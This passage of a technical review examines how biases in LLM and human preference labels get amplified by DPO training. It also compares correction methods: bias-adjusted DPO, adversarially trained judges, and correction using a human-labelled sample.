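| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |
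| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 98.8% | 50.5% | 50.3% | 99.5% | 55.2% |

The amplification was large but well short of the optimum. A probability of 96.4% means odds of about 27 to 1, whereas the formula predicts about 22,000 to 1 for a bias of 1. In log-odds, the small Qwen model moved about a third of the way to the optimum. Training lasted only 1,000 steps. In a separate pair of runs, quadrupling the learning rate brought the model closer to the optimum, raising the probability of women's names from 95.2% to 99.6%.

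Training on human labels gave less uniform results. In MultiPref, annotators favoured longer responses and formatted responses almost equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. But DPO made the small Qwen model's answers 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third, while the share of formatted answers rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. This may be partly because the two responses being compared differed markedly in length in 59% of the judgments, but in formatting in only 26%. The size of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much a short training run will amplify it.

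### A correction inside DPO

The method that gives the paper its name, bias-adjusted DPO, puts the missing term back. It fits each label with

σ(u + b·(d_chosen − d_rejected))

where u is DPO's usual margin between the two responses. Training adjusts b along with the model, and the developer discards b afterwards. If the chosen response has the favoured attribute, b already explains part of the choice, so the pair changes the model less. If the other response won despite the bias, the pair changes the model more. When both responses have the attribute or neither does, the method is identical to ordinary DPO.

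On the signed answers, the correction removed 81–95% of the shift in the Qwen and Llama models. A reward model scored the corrected models' answers, without their signatures, about as highly as those of models trained with ordinary DPO. The method requires negligible extra computation because it adds as little as one number per attribute.

The test favoured the method, because the simulated votes followed the formula that the correction assumes. The percentages also describe the model's probabilities for the 89 names, not the names it wrote. In the small Qwen model's generated signatures, correcting with one number per attribute removed about two-thirds of the shift towards women's names and less than half of the shift towards Black-coded names. Sampling distorts these figures, because many Black-coded names begin with the same word piece, such as "La", and the sampling method favours common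 beginnings. Even before preference training, when the probabilities were balanced, 79% of the signatures had a Black-coded name. Ferrara and colleagues prefer probabilities for this reason, but users see the generated names.

The developer also has to declare every important bias. When the researchers declared only gender, the correction removed 28% of the gender shift and 1% of the race shift. The model moved towards the names of Black women, so the uncorrected preference for Black-coded names raised the share of women's names too. A developer could avoid the problem for invented signatures by deleting the names before labelling. The correction is more useful for attributes that a program can detect but not remove, such as length.

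On MultiPref, the correction removed about half of the lengthening, which may be the right amount because some longer answers are better. After ordinary DPO, the small Qwen model's preferences matched human labels 13 percentage points more often on pairs that differed markedly in length than on other pairs, a sign that it had learned the length bias. The correction reduced this gap to between zero and two points. An older method that penalises length removed 77% of the lengthening but left the model preferring shorter answers. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens but strengthened the bias towards formatting, raising the share of answers with formatting to 70%.

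With the signed answers, giving more weight to the annotators whom the model fits worst removed only 4–18% of the shift. Such methods address disagreement between annotators, but here most annotators shared the bias. A panel of LLM annotators with a common bias would pose the same problem.

### Why the labels cannot set the target

Let a be the extra value the model learns to give an attribute, and b_k the bias of annotator k. When two versions of an answer differ only in the attribute, the annotator's choice depends on a + b_k. As in the letter audit, the probability of the labels stays the same if a rises and every b_k falls by the same amount.

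Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels do fix the difference between any two annotators' biases, but not the average bias. The annotators must be connected through shared pairs in which only one response has the attribute. Suppose one annotator chooses the woman's name between equal answers 82% of the time and another does so 62% of the time, which are log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5. These three explanations fit equally well:

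| Value of the attribute itself | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The second annotator is biased towards women's names in the first row, neutral in the second and biased against them in the third. In every row, the first annotator's bias is higher by one. In the experiment, a version of the correction estimated a separate bias for each annotator, and its estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 and 0.98. Adding the same amount to every bias doesn't change a correlation, so these results are consistent with the theorem.

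When a single LLM labels the whole dataset, there are no differences between annotators to learn from. The labels determine only the sum of the reward an attribute deserves and the annotator's bias toward it, so they can't show how much of that sum is bias. Someone has to decide how to divide it, and that decision determines how often the trained model uses the attribute.

In the main experiments, the starting model's rate acts as the target because b starts at zero and learns much faster than the model, so it absorbs most of the tilt before the model does. Any bias in the starting model therefore remains. The outcome also depends on training settings as well as the labels. At four times the normal learning rate, the correction removed 72% of the gender shift and 55% of the race shift, compared with 93% and 84% at the normal rate, although b for gender settled at almost the same value.

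A developer can instead choose a target rate t. If the model currently uses the attribute at rate p, the required change is

c = β × {log[t / (1 − t)] − log[p / (1 − p)]}

For the Llama model after ordinary DPO, moving from 96.7% to 50% requires an offset of c = 0.1 × (0 − 3.38) = −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues tested such an offset on the small Qwen model without any annotator. The model answered 3,000 new prompts, a program made pairs by changing the names in the answers, and a short second round of training applied the offset. The calculated offset brought the rates down only to 74% for women's names and 75% for Black-coded names. After they calibrated it, the rates averaged 50% and 47% over three runs. But in one run with balanced probabilities, 69% of the generated signatures still had a Black woman's name.

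Equal rates are a sensible target for invented names. There is no equally obvious target for length, dialect or political opinion.

### Evidence from real preference training

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, examined open models trained on real preferences instead of planted biases. They compared four Llama and Pythia models before and after DPO, again with β = 0.1. The training data came from three datasets without LLM preference labels, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and one built from Reddit.

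In the first test, the models continued 90,000 sentence openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier labelled each continuation as negative about the person or not. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the continuations were negative about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than about people with binary identities. Fine-tuning here means training a model to imitate example responses.

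| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned | DPO only | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, hardly changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. When fine-tuning came first, the final gap was wider than the base model's in three of the four models, but DPO caused only part of that increase. It added about three points to the gap in the fine-tuned versions of Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, while in Llama 13B fine-tuning had already caused nearly all the widening.

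Ovalle and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning matters so much. Some preference data includes insults or sexual content to show a model what to refuse. A model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses can't learn from their contrast with the rejected ones, so it may reproduce harmful content that appears in the chosen responses.

The second test used 15,600 pairs of stigmatising statements that differed only in the group they described. For each pair, it recorded which statement DPO had made more likely relative to the model before DPO, counting small differences the same as large ones. If DPO treated the groups alike, this would be the statement about gender-diverse people in about half the pairs. It was in 51–92% of pairs, with the highest figure for the fine-tuned Llama 13B. In the other three models, fine-tuning before DPO lowered this figure, although it had widened the gap in the first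 test. The two tests therefore gave conflicting results on whether fine-tuning helps.

Ovalle and colleagues showed that training on preferences for helpful and harmless answers does not reliably remove a bias and can increase it. They did not separate the effect of the preference data from that of biases already in the models, so their study can't show how much of the change came from the labels. Their search for terms such as "transgender" found only about 1,300 examples across the three datasets.

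*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* found that a biased annotator can also pass on traits through labels on neutral text. Reading the responses is therefore not enough to rule out a bias.

### What happens over repeated rounds

If a developer uses a trained model as the next annotator, its bias can return in the new labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied such loops in image labelling and text generation. In each round, people supply m new examples and the latest model supplies k. If training produces a model whose bias exceeds that of its data by at most δ, the total increase over any number of rounds is at most

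δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 5δ when one example in five comes from humans, and 100δ when one in a hundred does. Without any new human examples, the formula gives no limit.

The way a model turns uncertainty into labels can also amplify bias. Suppose that two-thirds of a set of ambiguous photographs of women in healthcare are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always gives the likelier label will call all of the women nurses, while one that chooses "nurse" two-thirds of the time will preserve the original proportion. An LLM annotator that always gives its likelier verdict behaves like the first model. Even before training begins, an annotator that leans only 55% towards one kind of response can end up choosing it in every close pair.

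Taori and Hashimoto did not test preference labels. Their bound is useful only when δ is small, and DPO with a small β can greatly increase a bias in one round.

### Training the annotator to resist irrelevant features

A developer can also try to remove the bias before labelling. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples designed to mislead them. For most kinds of bias, GPT-4o wrote extra answers with subtle errors and a prominent feature such as a confident tone. It then checked that the original better answer was still better, which eliminated 11.9% of the examples.

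A generative judge trained first on a small set of GPT-4o's written judgments, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The reward models learned to score the better answer above both the ordinary wrong answer and the misleading ones. The table gives results on JudgeBiasBench, pooled over all the biases that apply to each judge.

| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on changed pairs |
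|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, generative | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, generative | Without misleading examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, generative | With misleading examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | With misleading examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
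| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | With misleading examples | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The lower bias rates are impressive, but the last column suggests an overcorrection. A judge that ignored the added features should be about equally accurate on the original and changed pairs. These judges were 5 to 7 points more accurate on the changed pairs, where the worse answer usually had the feature, so they may have learned to penalize answers that have it.

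In training, statements of gender or race appeared in the extra wrong answers, so a judge could learn that "I am a woman" is a sign of a bad answer. The benchmark puts such statements in the better answer, so a judge that learned this would become more biased. Identity tests make up only 14% of the pairs for generative judges, and Zhou and colleagues give no separate results for gender and race after training, so the pooled improvement could hide worse results on these tests. A safer training set would include identity statements equally often in better and worse answers.

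The method also requires more resources than bias-adjusted DPO. It needs thousands of generated examples and training on eight high-end graphics processors, and developers can apply it to a commercial model only if they can train that model. The misleading examples also slightly reduced the generative judge's general ability. On four other benchmarks, its agreement with the correct labels was 1 to 4 points lower than after the same training without those examples. Using more misleading examples generally led to larger drops.

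### Correcting the labels with a human sample

If people label a small part of the data, a developer can estimate how the LLM annotator's labels differ from theirs and subtract the difference. Xia and colleagues apply this to DPO's training loss, the quantity that training minimises:

corrected loss = average loss with LLM labels − average over the human sample of (loss with LLM label − loss with human label)

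In a simplified example, a language model prefers standard English to African American English in 70% of 100,000 pairs. In a random sample of 2,000 of those pairs, the model prefers standard English 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. Subtracting the 15-point difference from the 70% for the full dataset gives 55% as the estimate of how often people would prefer standard English across all the pairs. If different models wrote the responses in the human-labelled sample and the larger dataset, the method also reweights the sample to match the larger dataset.

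The method needs fewer human labels when the LLM annotator agrees with people more often. In the theoretical bound, n human labels reduce one part of the error as much as n/ν would without the LLM annotator, where ν is the share of pairs on which human and LLM labels differ. If they differ on 20% of pairs, 2,000 human labels reduce that part of the error as much as 10,000 would without the annotator.

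The table shows win rates against reference answers for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, the corrected version, and DPO on labels that are all correct.

| Task and source of label errors | Ordinary DPO | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels reversed at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels reversed at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

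None of the tests measured a societal bias. In the first two, the "human" sample covered 20% of the pairs and the correction recovered about 90% of the loss, but the labels were reversed at random, so the errors didn't favour any group. The third test was closer to real LLM labelling. A small Qwen model was the annotator, a larger one stood in for people, and the correction recovered about 60% of the loss. The larger model also judged the final answers, which may have favoured models trained on its preferences.

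A random sample may contain too few pairs with a rare identity cue to estimate precisely how often the response with the cue wins. If 2% of pairs contain the cue, a random sample of 2,000 includes about 40 of them, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The developer should have people label many more pairs with the cue, then give each of those pairs less weight in training to offset the oversampling.

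The human sample also gives the correction a target, which the LLM labels don't provide, so the correction preserves any prejudice that people share with the LLM annotator. Removing that shared prejudice requires labels it can't affect, such as those from a panel that doesn't see the signatures.

Human labels are probably the largest expense. PRIMEAPE's detailed annotations cost about $5 each, and at that rate, labelling 20% of a dataset of 60,000 pairs would cost $60,000.
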